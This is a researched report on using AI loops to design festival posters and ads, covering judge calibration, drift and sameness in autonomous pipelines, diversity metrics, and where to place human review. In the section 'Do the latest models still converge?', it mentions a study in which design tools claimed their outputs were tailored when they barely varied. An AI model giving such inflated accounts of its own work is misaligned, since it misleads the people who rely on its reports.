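- The winning posters share a feature that nobody asked for, such as the same glowing background.
- The score hardly changes when someone blurs the date or swaps in another act's poster. Ghiasvand and colleagues found that critiques written without the photograph were almost as similar to human critiques as those written with it, by one measure, so a plausible critique doesn't prove that the model used the picture.
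- The judge changes its choice when the same two posters appear in the opposite order.

If any of these appears, the organisers should stop using the scores to select posters and go back to the last batch the designer approved. They should then repeat the calibration with new labels that cover the posters the judge overrated. They should also recalibrate whenever the judge or the image model changes version, even if the scores look normal.

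## Letting the whole loop run without a person

Once it has rule checks and a tested judge, the festival could connect every stage from the brief to the finished poster and let the software run without a person. Systems built this way already make usable posters. The main risks are that a design drifts from its brief over repeated rounds and that the designs for different acts look alike. It helps to treat these as separate problems, because a remedy for drift may not make the designs more varied.

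### From draft to finished poster in AutoDesign

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDesign*, describe a system that turns a scientific paper into a conference poster:

1. **Ingestion.** The program extracts the paper's outline, main claims, figures and tables, records where each came from and plans the poster. This material stays available for the rest of the run.
2. **Draft.** A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code, builds the poster as a web page with editable text.
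3. **Blocking checks.** Fixed rules look for missing images, text that overflows or overlaps, figures without a traceable source and breaches of the typographic rules. A poster that passes goes straight to finalisation.
4. **Visual critique.** If the poster fails, a model that can read images comments on its layout, readability and appearance.
5. **Revision.** The agent receives the failed checks and the critique, edits the affected parts of the code and submits the poster again. It has up to 12 attempts.
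6. **Finalisation.** The program typesets the formulas and packs everything into one file.

In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, the first draft cut off part of a panel. The agent made room for the panel, then adjusted the header and figures. The critic's score rose from 0.36 to 0.78 by the ninth attempt, which the system accepted. Another run took 40 minutes and cost less than $3.

The festival would need to change some of these rules. The critic reviews a poster only after it fails a check, so a dull poster that breaks no rule gets no critique. The system also doesn't block a poster whose numbers differ from the paper's, but it should block a festival poster with a wrong date. If all 12 attempts fail, the system searches them for one it can still deliver, whereas the festival would probably prefer it to stop.

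On a benchmark of 100 papers, AutoDesign scored 78.3 out of 100 with the model Claude 4.8. The same model scored 70.0 as an ordinary coding agent, and the commercial system Claude Design scored 70.9. Luo and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves, so their blind test with people is more informative. Eleven volunteers made 933 comparisons between posters from four automated systems. Counting each tie as half a win, they preferred AutoDesign's poster to the ordinary agent's 61% of the time and to Claude Design's 68% of the time.

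The volunteers agreed with one another only slightly (alpha of 0.10). Luo and colleagues describe the posters as average conference quality, but the blind test included no posters made by people, so it can't show how the generated posters compare with a designer's.

The choice of model strongly affected both price and quality. On ten papers, the estimated cost of the designing model ranged from $0.27 per poster, for a score of 55, to $10.02, for a score of 81. At those prices, 40 posters would cost about $11 to $400.

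Luo and colleagues also had a coding agent improve the pipeline. The agent changed one component at a time, and the system kept a change only if it raised scores on one set of papers without lowering them on another. The process ran for at least 123 rounds over seven days. They tracked the poster for one paper, and its score levelled off until a person suggested a new direction. Only a person could prompt a change to the scoring program, because the loop had no way to detect that the program was biased.

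### Building a poster one element at a time

*PSDesigner* (Shuai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in Adobe Photoshop. One model reads the brief, lists the visual elements needed, and finds or generates the pictures and text. A second model decides where to put each element and which effects to apply, and a program carries out its instructions using more than 70 Photoshop operations. After each insertion, the second model checks the result and repairs any weak layers in the same group. It was trained to do this by restoring professional Photoshop files in which the position or opacity of some layers had been spoiled.

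People rated PSDesigner's posters from 1 to 10 alongside those of five other systems. PSDesigner ranked first for layout, with 9.12 against 8.15 for the next best. It scored 8.09 for visual quality, slightly below two of the other systems, and ranked fourth for innovation, with 6.98.

In a separate test, the system arranged elements taken from existing designs, and a model scored the results:

| Version | Quality | Layout | Colour harmony |
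|---|---|---|---|
| Original designs | 8.13 | 9.18 | 8.90 |
| PSDesigner | 7.85 | 7.43 | 6.77 |
| PSDesigner without the repair step | 6.05 | 5.88 | 5.90 |

The scoring model belongs to the same Qwen family as PSDesigner's planning model, so it may have scored PSDesigner too highly. Such a bias can't easily explain the drop when Shuai and colleagues removed the repair step, since both versions used the same planner. So an automated revision step seems well worth having, although the layouts still fell well short of the originals. PSDesigner's loop ends when it has placed every element, not when the poster passes a check, so the festival would have to add its own checks on dates and logos.

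### What happened when a loop lost its brief

AutoDesign's agent has access to the source material at every revision, and PSDesigner works through a list of elements drawn from the brief. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied a loop with no such reference. The image model Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a prompt. LLaVA, a model that describes images, then wrote a caption of up to 50 words, which became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

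Hintze and colleagues ran each of 100 very different prompts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs. Temperature controls how random the captioning model's choice of words is. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents during a crisis. Its pictures moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room.

Other runs ended in similarly generic scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call this "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the captions change more from round to round but didn't prevent the convergence.

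Hintze and colleagues grouped the final captions from all 700 runs and found 12 kinds of image. That number is approximate and depends on the grouping method. Grouping the runs separately by temperature gave roughly 15 to 20 kinds at each temperature, yet the full collection can't really contain fewer kinds than one of its parts. But the repetition is also plain from the pictures.

They then tested 16 pairs of models, combining four image generators with four captioning models, and ran each pair 40 times. The pictures again ended in clusters of similar images, though the clusters varied somewhat from pair to pair. The captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed between rounds, and the image generator only 0.2%. The choice of captioning model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of image generator in a loop like this.

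Several limitations make it hard to apply this result directly to the festival. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The loop dropped the original prompt after the first picture, and a 50-word caption can't carry every detail forward. The instructions also asked for descriptions in "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured dramatic scenery. No person or program compared a picture with the original request or rejected a bad one.

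Hintze and colleagues argue for safeguards against convergence and for continued human involvement. Their experiment supports the safeguards, but it had no condition where a person took part or where the software saw the brief again. They also point out that when people retell stories or redraw pictures from memory in a chain, the content drifts towards what they expect. A chain of designers who saw only each other's descriptions might lose the festival's brief too. The result shows what happens when nothing keeps the loop to its brief, but a person isn't the only possible way to do that.

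### Replacing Picbreeder's users with models

Selection alone may not be enough to keep designs varied. Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let people evolve abstract pictures with an interactive genetic algorithm, publish the results, and continue from results others had published. Its users produced an archive that includes recognisable faces, insects and cars, although nobody had set those as goals.

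For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In each session, the model started from an archived picture or a random set, chose parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, and published one result. A full experiment had 2,000 sessions, and the team ran each version six times.

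To measure variety, they represented every picture as a list of numbers, as Ju and Aral did with the texts of ads, and picked 100 pictures that were as far apart as possible. Visual coverage is the smallest radius at which equal spheres around those 100 contain the whole archive, so a more varied archive has a larger radius. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions. A third measure, semantic recall, shows how closely the archive's best matches resemble 1,824 common objects.

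| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Model, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Model, with 25% of its choices made at random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |

For the version with 1,000 personalities, another model wrote short character descriptions, and each session used a randomly chosen one. This version's archive matched the human archive in semantic coverage. However, 10 to 20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey noise.

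The measure helps explain how both can be true. The size of the spheres depends on the most unusual pictures in the archive, and noise is unlike almost everything else. Near-copies don't reduce the score. The default model published dozens of slight variations on the same few forms, including a fox, yet its coverage was about the same as that of random choice. This kind of score is only meaningful if a person or program has first removed the unusable designs.

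The experiment had no brief, so it is more relevant to finding ideas for the 40 posters than to adapting the 960 ads. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also more than a year old. But a newer model doesn't necessarily produce more varied work, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor in the same test.

### Do the latest models still converge?

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of late-2026 models. It tested 15 models on 80 pairs of briefs for app and web screens. The briefs in each pair had the same goal but concerned different products, and left the visual style open. A program scored how different two designs were, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.

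| Designs compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Same model, paired briefs | 0.581 |
| Different models, same brief | 0.592 |
| Human design and model design, same brief | 0.764 |
| Same model, unrelated tasks | 0.811 |
| Two human designs, paired briefs | 0.902 |

All the models met more than 90% of the criteria in their briefs, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the human designs. But the models met the criteria in much the same way each time, even though each design was a fresh attempt with no feedback from earlier ones. The designs are therefore already similar at the first draft, and keeping a loop faithful to its brief won't change that.

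Switching models does not easily solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other models (0.646), but they changed least between paired briefs (0.472). A festival that used it might get posters that look different from other festivals' posters but very similar to one another.

The human figure of 0.902 is probably too high a standard for one designer. Several designers contributed, and they adapted different examples from public libraries, so the two designs in a pair could come from different people. Rusia and colleagues also work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools, and they didn't ask the models for variety. The gap is probably too large for these points to explain all of it.

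*Design Theater* (2026) also gives reason to doubt a system's account of its own work. It reports reduced variation across five interface-generating tools, although the tools presented their designs as tailored to the situation. If the festival's software explains why each poster suits its act, the explanation is not evidence that the posters differ.

There is less evidence on repeated rounds with recent image models. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) describes visible damage after one edit of a generated image, stray lines and colour shifts after two edits, and severe loss of detail after three or more. This loss of picture quality differs from the drift in subject that Hintze and colleagues observed, but both come from using each output as the next starting point.

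### Measuring convergence in a batch

To detect drift during a run, the festival can record how much a design changes from one round to the next and how far it has moved from the brief. It needs both numbers because small changes show that a loop has settled, but not whether it has settled close to the brief. In the loops that Hintze and colleagues ran at low temperatures, the captions eventually changed by only about 0.13 per round, but by then they were about 0.85 from the original prompt, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated.

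For sameness across a finished batch, one useful measure is the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different designs a set contains. A program fills in a table with the similarity of every pair of designs, from 0 to 1, and divides it by the number of designs. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two posters with a similarity of s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. Two identical posters score 1, and two with nothing in common score 2. The score depends on how the program measures similarity, so only scores from the same program are comparable.

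The 40 posters should share the festival's colours and logo, so a better standard than a score of 40 is the score of a set that the organisers already consider varied enough, such as last year's. If last year's 40 posters score 15 and this year's score 6, the software has probably converged.

Another check is to make five posters for each of ten acts, then compare the average difference between posters for different acts with the average for posters of the same act. Changing the act hardly changes the poster if the averages are 0.30 for different acts and 0.28 for the same act, but it does if they are 0.50 and 0.20. Nobody has validated this check for festival posters, but it needs only 50 images and no human ratings.

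A model can also repeatedly remove the poster least like the rest. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) tested this on mixed sets of images from different methods, and the order of removal broadly agreed with the Vendi scores. For the festival, the posters left at the end would show the software's default design.

### Remedies that need no person

The easiest protection against drift is to include the original brief in every revision and compare each new version with it. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* goes further and recommends rewriting the instructions and starting again from the original image, but this discards any improvements made along the way. A file with separate layers avoids most of this problem, because the software can edit one part without changing the rest.

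Some indirect evidence supports anchoring a loop this way. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), image models retrained on their own output settled when labels specified what each image should show. Without labels, they were still drifting after 100 generations. Even the models with labels drifted some distance before settling, and the test used simple image collections, so an anchor limits drift but may not prevent it.

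Variety needs a different approach, and simply asking for it works poorly. Triaridis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra design 20 folding chairs in 3D, each in a separate run, and then 20 more with an instruction to make each one different from the last. The second set was more varied, but an AI agent rated its quality at 71 on average, compared with 82 for the first set.

Their own method takes the choice of what to vary away from the model. A model compares existing designs in small groups and lists the features that distinguish them. A program then counts which features occur together and draws a plausible combination at random, and the generating model has to build a design with those features. The chairs made this way were the most varied of the three sets, with a quality score of 84. It also worked for pictures. For sets of ten images from GPT Image 2, the average Vendi score was:

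| Instructions | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| The same prompt each time | 2.16 |
| Prompt rewritten separately for each image | 3.19 |
| Ten rewrites made together, to be different | 4.32 |
| Features drawn from existing images | 6.73 |

Running the whole loop without a person requires a collection of existing designs and the work of labelling them. Designing the chairs took 160 examples, from which the model derived 447 features. The festival could use posters from earlier years, but the new posters would then mostly recombine old ideas.

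Another option is to give each design a separate starting direction. *SoftwareGym* (2026) describes a system that writes ten distinct design directions, gives each to a different AI designer and rejects layouts too similar to the others. Its average score for layout variety was 83.6, compared with 4.9 when the system was told only that the ten layouts should differ. The score used the same representation of layout as the rejection rule, which probably exaggerates the gain. Even so, none of the 12 sets made with the simple instruction passed the rule. The method requires running more agents and discarding more designs.

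Assigning personalities is a looser version of the same idea, and it had problems in the Picbreeder experiment. With ten personalities, visual coverage was no better than with none. One personality that sought the colour of terracotta filled part of the archive with almost identical red-brown squares. With 1,000 personalities, variety improved but the noise appeared, so this remedy would also need a judge that rejects unreadable images.

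Random choices have a similar drawback. When Earle and colleagues replaced a quarter of the model's selections with random ones, coverage rose and semantic recall held steady, but the pictures tended to be less refined. When they replaced three-quarters, recall fell to 0.084. The festival could allow some randomness while the software explores ideas and turn it off for the final revisions.

Giving the model a longer memory to prevent repetition was less reliable. Without access to its previous choices, the model published many duplicates, and including one earlier step helped. But with ten steps, visual coverage fell to 0.512, below the 0.527 with no memory, and several runs filled up with pictures of soda cans seen from above.

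A novelty reward scores a design by its distance from the designs nearest to it. Hintze and colleagues suggest adding one to image loops but didn't test that. They used one to choose their starting prompts, repeatedly replacing the least novel of 100 prompts when a new one scored higher. After 2,000 attempts, the average distance between neighbouring prompts had risen from 0.63 to 0.75, but many of the resulting scenes were so elaborate that a picture could hardly convey them. A novelty reward for posters would therefore need a minimum standard of quality, or unusable designs could score well.

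For the festival, the most promising combination is to pick a different direction for each act from a collection of earlier posters, keep the brief in every revision, and reject any poster too close to one already accepted. The software should pick all 40 directions before it makes any posters. Otherwise the last act's poster has to differ from 39 others, and the easiest way for the software to achieve that may be to make something that doesn't look like a festival poster.

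## Choosing the stage at which a person steps in

The festival could also deal with drift and sameness by bringing a person back at one stage and leaving the rest to the software. The designer might write an idea for each act, draw the posters, comment on them or make the last changes. If the organisers can pay for only one of these, they need to know which helps most. The most direct evidence comes from short stories. In October, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* what happened when people took a single role in an otherwise automated writing process.

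### One human role in a chain of AI writers

Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. At each stage, a new contributor received the story prompt and the previous contributor's output. Reviewers could comment on the text, but only revisers could change it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did the AI stages, with no memory of earlier ones.

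Li and colleagues compared six arrangements. People did every stage in one, and AI did every stage in another. In each of the other four, people did only one stage, which was planning, writing, reviewing or revising. Each arrangement had about 24 chains across four story prompts. The final data cover 333 participants and 427 stories, counting each chain's draft and two revisions separately.

Another 227 people, four per story, rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing which arrangement had produced them. To measure diversity, a program compared the meaning of each story with that of others written from the same prompt in the same arrangement. A score of 0 would mean the stories were identical.

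On average, the all-AI stories were rated more creative than the all-human stories (5.10 versus 4.35), but they differed much less from one another (0.19 versus 0.53 for diversity). In two of the all-AI chains, the model produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

Putting people in one role changed the diversity of the final stories by very different amounts:

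| Human role | Final diversity | Change since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | 0.401 | +0.23 |
| Plan | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Write | 0.278 | −0.08 |
| Review | 0.214 | Slight rise |

Li and colleagues in one place label the 0.401 as the result for reviewing, but their other results show that it is the result for revising. A human plan closed roughly half the gap between the all-AI and all-human stories. The difference between revising and planning was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Stories with human reviewers were no more diverse than all-AI stories at any point.

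Creativity did not differ significantly among the four placements, but 24 chains per arrangement are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The final averages ranged from 5.33 with human reviewers to 4.54 with human revisers, a gap about as large as the one between the all-AI and all-human stories. Human revising may well have made the stories less creative.

### Why plans lasted and comments had little effect

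Li and colleagues used another model, Grok 4.6, to classify the changes that contributors made in the all-human and all-AI chains. The AI mostly kept the plot it received and reworded it. Paraphrases made up 44% of its changes, and added detail another 10%. People dropped part of the story (14%) or gave it a different function (8%) more often than the AI did.

This could explain why the effect of a human plan lasted. An unusual plot in the plan can survive several rounds of rewording. A human draft loses more because part of what makes it different is its wording, which the AI replaces. Human-planned and human-written stories were about equally diverse as drafts, but the human-planned ones were more diverse by 0.08 at the end. The human writers had also started from an AI's plan, which probably limited how far their stories could differ. This explanation is partly an inference, since the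 classification didn't cover the mixed chains.

Reviewers depended on the AI to act on their comments, and Li and colleagues say it mostly didn't. Revisers made their changes directly, and no AI stage followed the last revision. Revisers also had two chances to change each story, while planners had one. The experiment therefore doesn't compare equal amounts of human work, which makes the plan's effect more impressive than it looks in the table.

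For the festival, a comment such as "move the singer off-centre" is useful only if the software makes the change. The organisers can test this by counting how many of 20 comments have the intended effect. If the software ignores most of them, the designer needs to be able to edit the poster directly.

### Weighing creativity against diversity

Which placement is best depends on how much the organisers value variety. Li and colleagues express this as a utility:

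U = u × Z(diversity) + (1 − u) × Z(creativity)

Each Z is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the average, which puts the two measures on the same scale. The weight u runs from 0, if only creativity matters, to 1, if only diversity matters. Reviewing had the highest utility when u was below 0.199, planning when it was between 0.199 and 0.502, and revising when it was above 0.502, while writing did not have the highest utility at any value of u.

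A switch happens where two placements have the same utility. If one placement leads by c in creativity and the other by d in diversity, then (1 − u) × c = u × d at that point, so

u = c / (c + d)

At the first switch, 0.199 / 0.801 is about 0.25, so reviewing's lead over planning in creativity was only about a quarter of planning's lead over reviewing in diversity. At the second, c and d were almost equal, so moving the person from planning to revising gained about as much diversity as it lost in creativity. Given these switches and the reported averages, human-planned stories would have scored about 5.0 for creativity if the formula used the raters' scores without further adjustment.

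Suppose the organisers want 40 good posters that also differ from one another, and set u at 0.35. Planning is then the best stage for the designer to step in, so the designer should write an idea for each act before the software draws anything. For a set of 40 collectors' prints, where variety matters more than the quality of any one print, the organisers might set u at 0.6 and have the designer revise the prints by hand.

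The 24 ad images for one act should look alike, so u is close to 0 and human review has the highest utility of the arrangements Li and colleagues compared. But they left the all-AI arrangement out of this comparison, and its stories were not significantly less creative than those with human reviewers, so the comparison is a weak reason to pay someone to comment on 960 ads.

The switching points are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places, because they rely on differences in creativity that the experiment didn't establish. If the four placements were equally creative, revising would be best at any weight above zero. The weights are hard to choose too, because few organisers think in standard deviations. Organisers could instead compare a more varied set of posters with a set of better individual posters, and decide which they would rather print.

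The formula also leaves out how long each act takes. If the designer needs ten minutes to write an idea and an hour to revise a finished poster, 40 acts take less than seven hours at the planning stage and 40 hours at the revision stage. An hour per revision may be too low an estimate, since Kawa needed almost 16 hours per picture to finish AI-generated illustrations by hand. Unless variety matters a great deal, the time saved is a further reason to favour planning.

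### What the experiment leaves open

The stories were only a few hundred words long, and neither the writers nor the raters were professionals. A professional's revisions might not have lowered the average creativity. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and the settings Li and colleagues used may have made its stories more alike than they needed to be. Increasing its randomness or giving each AI contributor a different personality made the all-AI stories more diverse, but still less diverse than the all-human ones. Rusia and colleagues found that late-2026 models also produced designs that resembled one another, so newer models probably still lack variety.

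A more important difference for the festival is that the human plans came from many people, whereas the festival has one designer, whose 40 ideas will probably be more alike. The organisers could ask each act to suggest a starting idea for the designer to develop. They could also have software derive the ideas from earlier posters, as Triaridis and colleagues did with chairs, but Li and colleagues did not compare human plans with plans made that way.

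The experiment also had no plain approve-or-reject gate. Its reviewers wrote comments but never chose between stories or stopped one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* reviews research on AI and creative thinking. Likewise, none of the studies of joint idea generation it discusses directly compared having an AI propose and a person judge with other ways of dividing the work.

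The weak result for reviewing is therefore not a reason to skip approval before posters are printed. A reviewer who is good at finding faults can keep bad posters from reaching the public, even though approval can't add ideas to a poster.

### Planning a picture instead of a story

Li and colleagues suggest that a human final touch could also work in visual art and design, but they tested only writing. The order of the stages probably matters at least as much for pictures, because an image model that redraws a designer's poster may keep little of the original, while an AI that revises a story can keep most of its plot.

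The kind of plan that works for a story is less likely to work unchanged for an image. A few sentences can specify the plot of a short story, but "a forest lit by lanterns" leaves most of a picture undecided. *reComposer* (2026), a paper on editable plans for image generation, notes that painters commonly treat composition, value (how light or dark each area is) and colour as separate decisions. A poster designer could therefore supply a rough sketch, a range of colours and a note on which areas should be dark, as well as the idea.

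The software can help with this before it draws anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a tool from Google DeepMind that shows its interpretation of a request as an editable diagram, separating what the user asked for from what the model added. The tool also asks questions, each with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button. If the model added a sunset to the folk singer's poster, for example, the designer could remove it before the tool generated a picture.

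Eight people from Google tried the tool, and all said its questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. The study had no control group and didn't test whether the pictures were better or more varied. One participant, a designer, felt that using only words left most of the styling to the model, which is another reason to include a sketch.

The designer should probably write down an idea before looking at any AI-generated images. According to *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026), a 2024 study by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed that early exposure to AI output can make people fixate on the first plausible idea.

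### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) tested different ways for a model to help someone develop an idea. They asked 486 people to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. One group worked alone and another used an ordinary chatbot. People in the other three groups wrote down an idea first, and then GPT-4.1 asked questions about it, suggested improvements or rewrote it, depending on the group. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the results.

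| Help from the model | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Both rewriting and questions improved quality significantly. Rewriting produced the highest average quality but the most similar ideas. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it further. Questions kept the ideas more varied and left people feeling more ownership, but participants rated the effort at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for rewriting.

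Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people who invented products for students. Questions and rewriting again improved the quality of the ideas. Questions led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite by the model, but not significantly more varied than a rewrite over several steps. For the festival, the results support having the software ask the designer questions about each act instead of improving the idea unasked.

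### Editing AI poems and co-creating them

McGuire and colleagues (2024) compared people who edited AI-generated poems with people who co-created poems with the AI. Hwang and Wu (2025), in *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, report that experts gave the co-created poems an average creativity score of 14.70 and the edited ones 12.53. The co-creators were also more confident in their creative ability (4.62 versus 3.74), and this confidence was statistically linked to the higher scores.

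The result was an early reason not to give people a finished AI draft to correct. It is less useful now for predicting quality, because the drafts have improved. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who mostly accepted the model's rewriting had the highest-rated ideas. But as drafts get better, editors also risk making a good draft worse. The low average for human revisers in the story experiment may be an example, although their changes also made the stories more varied.

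### Ownership and enjoyment

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), people tended to feel ownership of AI-assisted work they had led or rewritten, but not of work they had only approved. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one person wrote. The researchers had asked for one task done with AI that felt like the person's own and one that didn't. Only 64 people described at least one task, and most were heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks.

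People can feel ownership of work they led, even if they couldn't have made it alone. Two of the respondents had wanted to produce children's books and graphic novels but couldn't illustrate them. When AI made the pictures they had imagined, they felt strong ownership of the results. This fits the case for human planning, but other research suggests that planning alone may not be enough to create a sense of ownership. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites earlier findings that people feel less ownership of a text the less of it they write. The eight users of the Google DeepMind tool rated their agency at 4.09 out of 5 on average, but their ownership at only 3.22. One user, who chose between the tool's options at every step, felt no ownership of the final product.

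Design students seem to feel more ownership when they use AI at the end of a project. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano in autumn 2025. About 71% agreed that they kept ownership of a project when AI checked whether they had missed anything, compared with 56% when AI only started them off. 31% felt less ownership of their projects since they had begun using AI, while 44% disagreed. Fewer than a third had used it to generate images, so the figures mostly concern research and writing.

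People also seem to enjoy creative work less when they use AI. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans and 250 Britons to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In both groups, positive feelings averaged about 5.5 out of 7 for the work made alone and 4.6 for the work made with AI. But participants may have used AI mostly for projects they cared less about. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the tasks people disowned were often ones they would rather not have had to do.

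Unlike Carson and colleagues, Li and colleagues compared stages. Writers rated their enjoyment about one point higher than reviewers did on a seven-point scale, although people in all the roles felt they had contributed about equally. Participants generally enjoyed working in a chain with AI about as much as in an all-human one. Each participant did a whole task without AI help. That may be more pleasant than sharing every step with a model, but these studies didn't test it.

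For the festival's designer, the least attractive job would probably be to comment on finished posters all day.

### The case for a final human edit

A plan can't prevent faults that appear only when someone puts the pieces together. *Generative AI for Video Trailer Synthesis* (Dharmaratnakar, Das and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, makes this case for film trailers. In studies it cites, viewers often rated AI-made trailers less appropriate than human-edited ones, often because the cuts didn't match the music or the voice-over. A video model can also generate a missing shot, so a trailer might show a confrontation that never happens in the film.

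Dharmaratnakar and colleagues therefore recommend that people and AI share the work when a company has to protect its brand or control the story closely. One of their examples is PodReels, a system in which AI picks highlights from a podcast and a human editor refines them. When an editor works last, no later AI stage can undo the changes, an advantage the human revisers also had in the story experiment.

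Dharmaratnakar and colleagues don't test trailers with and without a final human edit, so the argument for that edit is based on known faults. A program could check for some of those faults, for example by measuring the time between each cut and the nearest musical beat, as they propose. Video models have also improved since the survey, which discusses OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2.

The case for human review is stronger for faults of meaning. If the festival made a video teaser, the software might add a guitarist who isn't in the band or a stage the festival doesn't have. Someone who knows the festival could notice this at once, while a program would need a list of everything that might be wrong. The organisers should also turn off any automatic changes by the ad platform so that the human edit is the last one.

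### Placements by aim

The festival can use different placements for different parts of the job. The table shows which placement the evidence best supports for each aim.

| Aim | Where the person steps in | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good posters that differ from one another | Before generation, with an idea and a sketch for each act | One experiment, by Li and colleagues, with short stories |
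| As much variety as possible | At the final revision, with no AI stage afterwards | Same experiment; creativity may fall |
| Many consistent ads at low cost | In no creative role, once a person has approved the poster they come from | Indirect; human comments made no significant difference to all-AI stories |
| A designer who feels like the author | At the plan, and again to edit by hand | Mostly self-reports, including those that Wei and colleagues collected |
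| A designer who enjoys the work | While making the poster | Li and colleagues found a clear difference only between writing and reviewing |
| A finished piece that fits together and invents nothing | At a final edit | Dharmaratnakar and colleagues argue for it but didn't test it |
| No faulty design reaches the public | At an approve-or-reject gate just before release | Li and colleagues didn't test such a gate |

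## Making a human review catch faults at a cost worth paying

An approve-or-reject gate just before release works like a factory's final inspection of its goods. It can let bad designs through, reject good ones, and cost more than the faults it prevents. A short calculation shows when it is worth the money.

### When it pays to review everything

Reviewing every design pays when

fault rate × catch rate × cost of a released fault > cost of a review

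The catch rate is the share of faulty designs that the review finds, so the left side is the average loss that one review prevents.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the festival's 1,000 designs are faulty, the reviewer catches 70% of those, and each fault that reaches the public costs $200 in reprints, wasted advertising and apologies to sponsors. Suppose also that each review takes three minutes at $40 an hour, and so costs $2. Each review then prevents an average of 0.03 × 0.70 × $200 = $4.20 in losses, so reviewing every design costs $2,000 and prevents $4,200 in losses. The reviewer still misses 9 of the 30 faulty designs.

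A reviewer will also reject some good designs, and somebody has to redo them. This adds to the cost of each review:

(1 − fault rate) × share of good designs rejected × cost of redoing one

If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the good designs and each rejected design costs $10 to redo, a review costs about $2.49, still well below $4.20. If a nervous reviewer rejects 20% of the good designs and each costs $15 to redo, the cost rises to $4.91 and the review loses money, although it finds the same 21 faults.

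Automatic checks change the result much more. Suppose a program removes 80% of the faulty designs before anyone looks at them:

| | No filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Designs to review | 1,000 | 976 |
| Faulty designs among them | 30 | 6 |
| Average saving per review | $4.20 | $0.86 |
| Total saving | $4,200 | $840 |
| Cost of reviewing everything | $2,000 | $1,952 |
| Faults released despite the review | 9 | About 2 |

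Reviewing everything after the filter no longer pays unless a released fault costs more than about $465.

The $200 average combines very different costs for posters and ads. A review after the filter saves about $6.50 if a faulty poster costs $1,500 to reprint, but about 20 cents if the organisers can withdraw a faulty ad for $50. On these figures, they should review all 40 posters and find something cheaper for the 960 ads.

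A cheaper option is a quicker look of 30 seconds, which costs about 33 cents. After the filter, at $200 a fault, it would pay for itself if it caught at least 27% of the remaining faults. Reviewers may not reach that rate, because the remaining faults are the ones the program couldn't find, and people sometimes do much worse.

### Checking a sample

The other option that takes little reviewer time is to review a random sample and use it to decide whether the rest needs checking. If a share p of the designs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen designs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if a sample of n designs contains no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For a fault-free sample of 300, the limit is about 1%.

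The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70% of faults, the true fault rate could be as high as 1.4%. The financial decision stays the same, because a review saves money only when the reviewer finds a fault. At $2 a review and $200 a fault, reviewing the rest pays only if the reviewer would find a fault in more than 1% of them, and a clean sample of 300 makes that unlikely. The sample costs $600, compared with $1,952 for reviewing all 976 designs.

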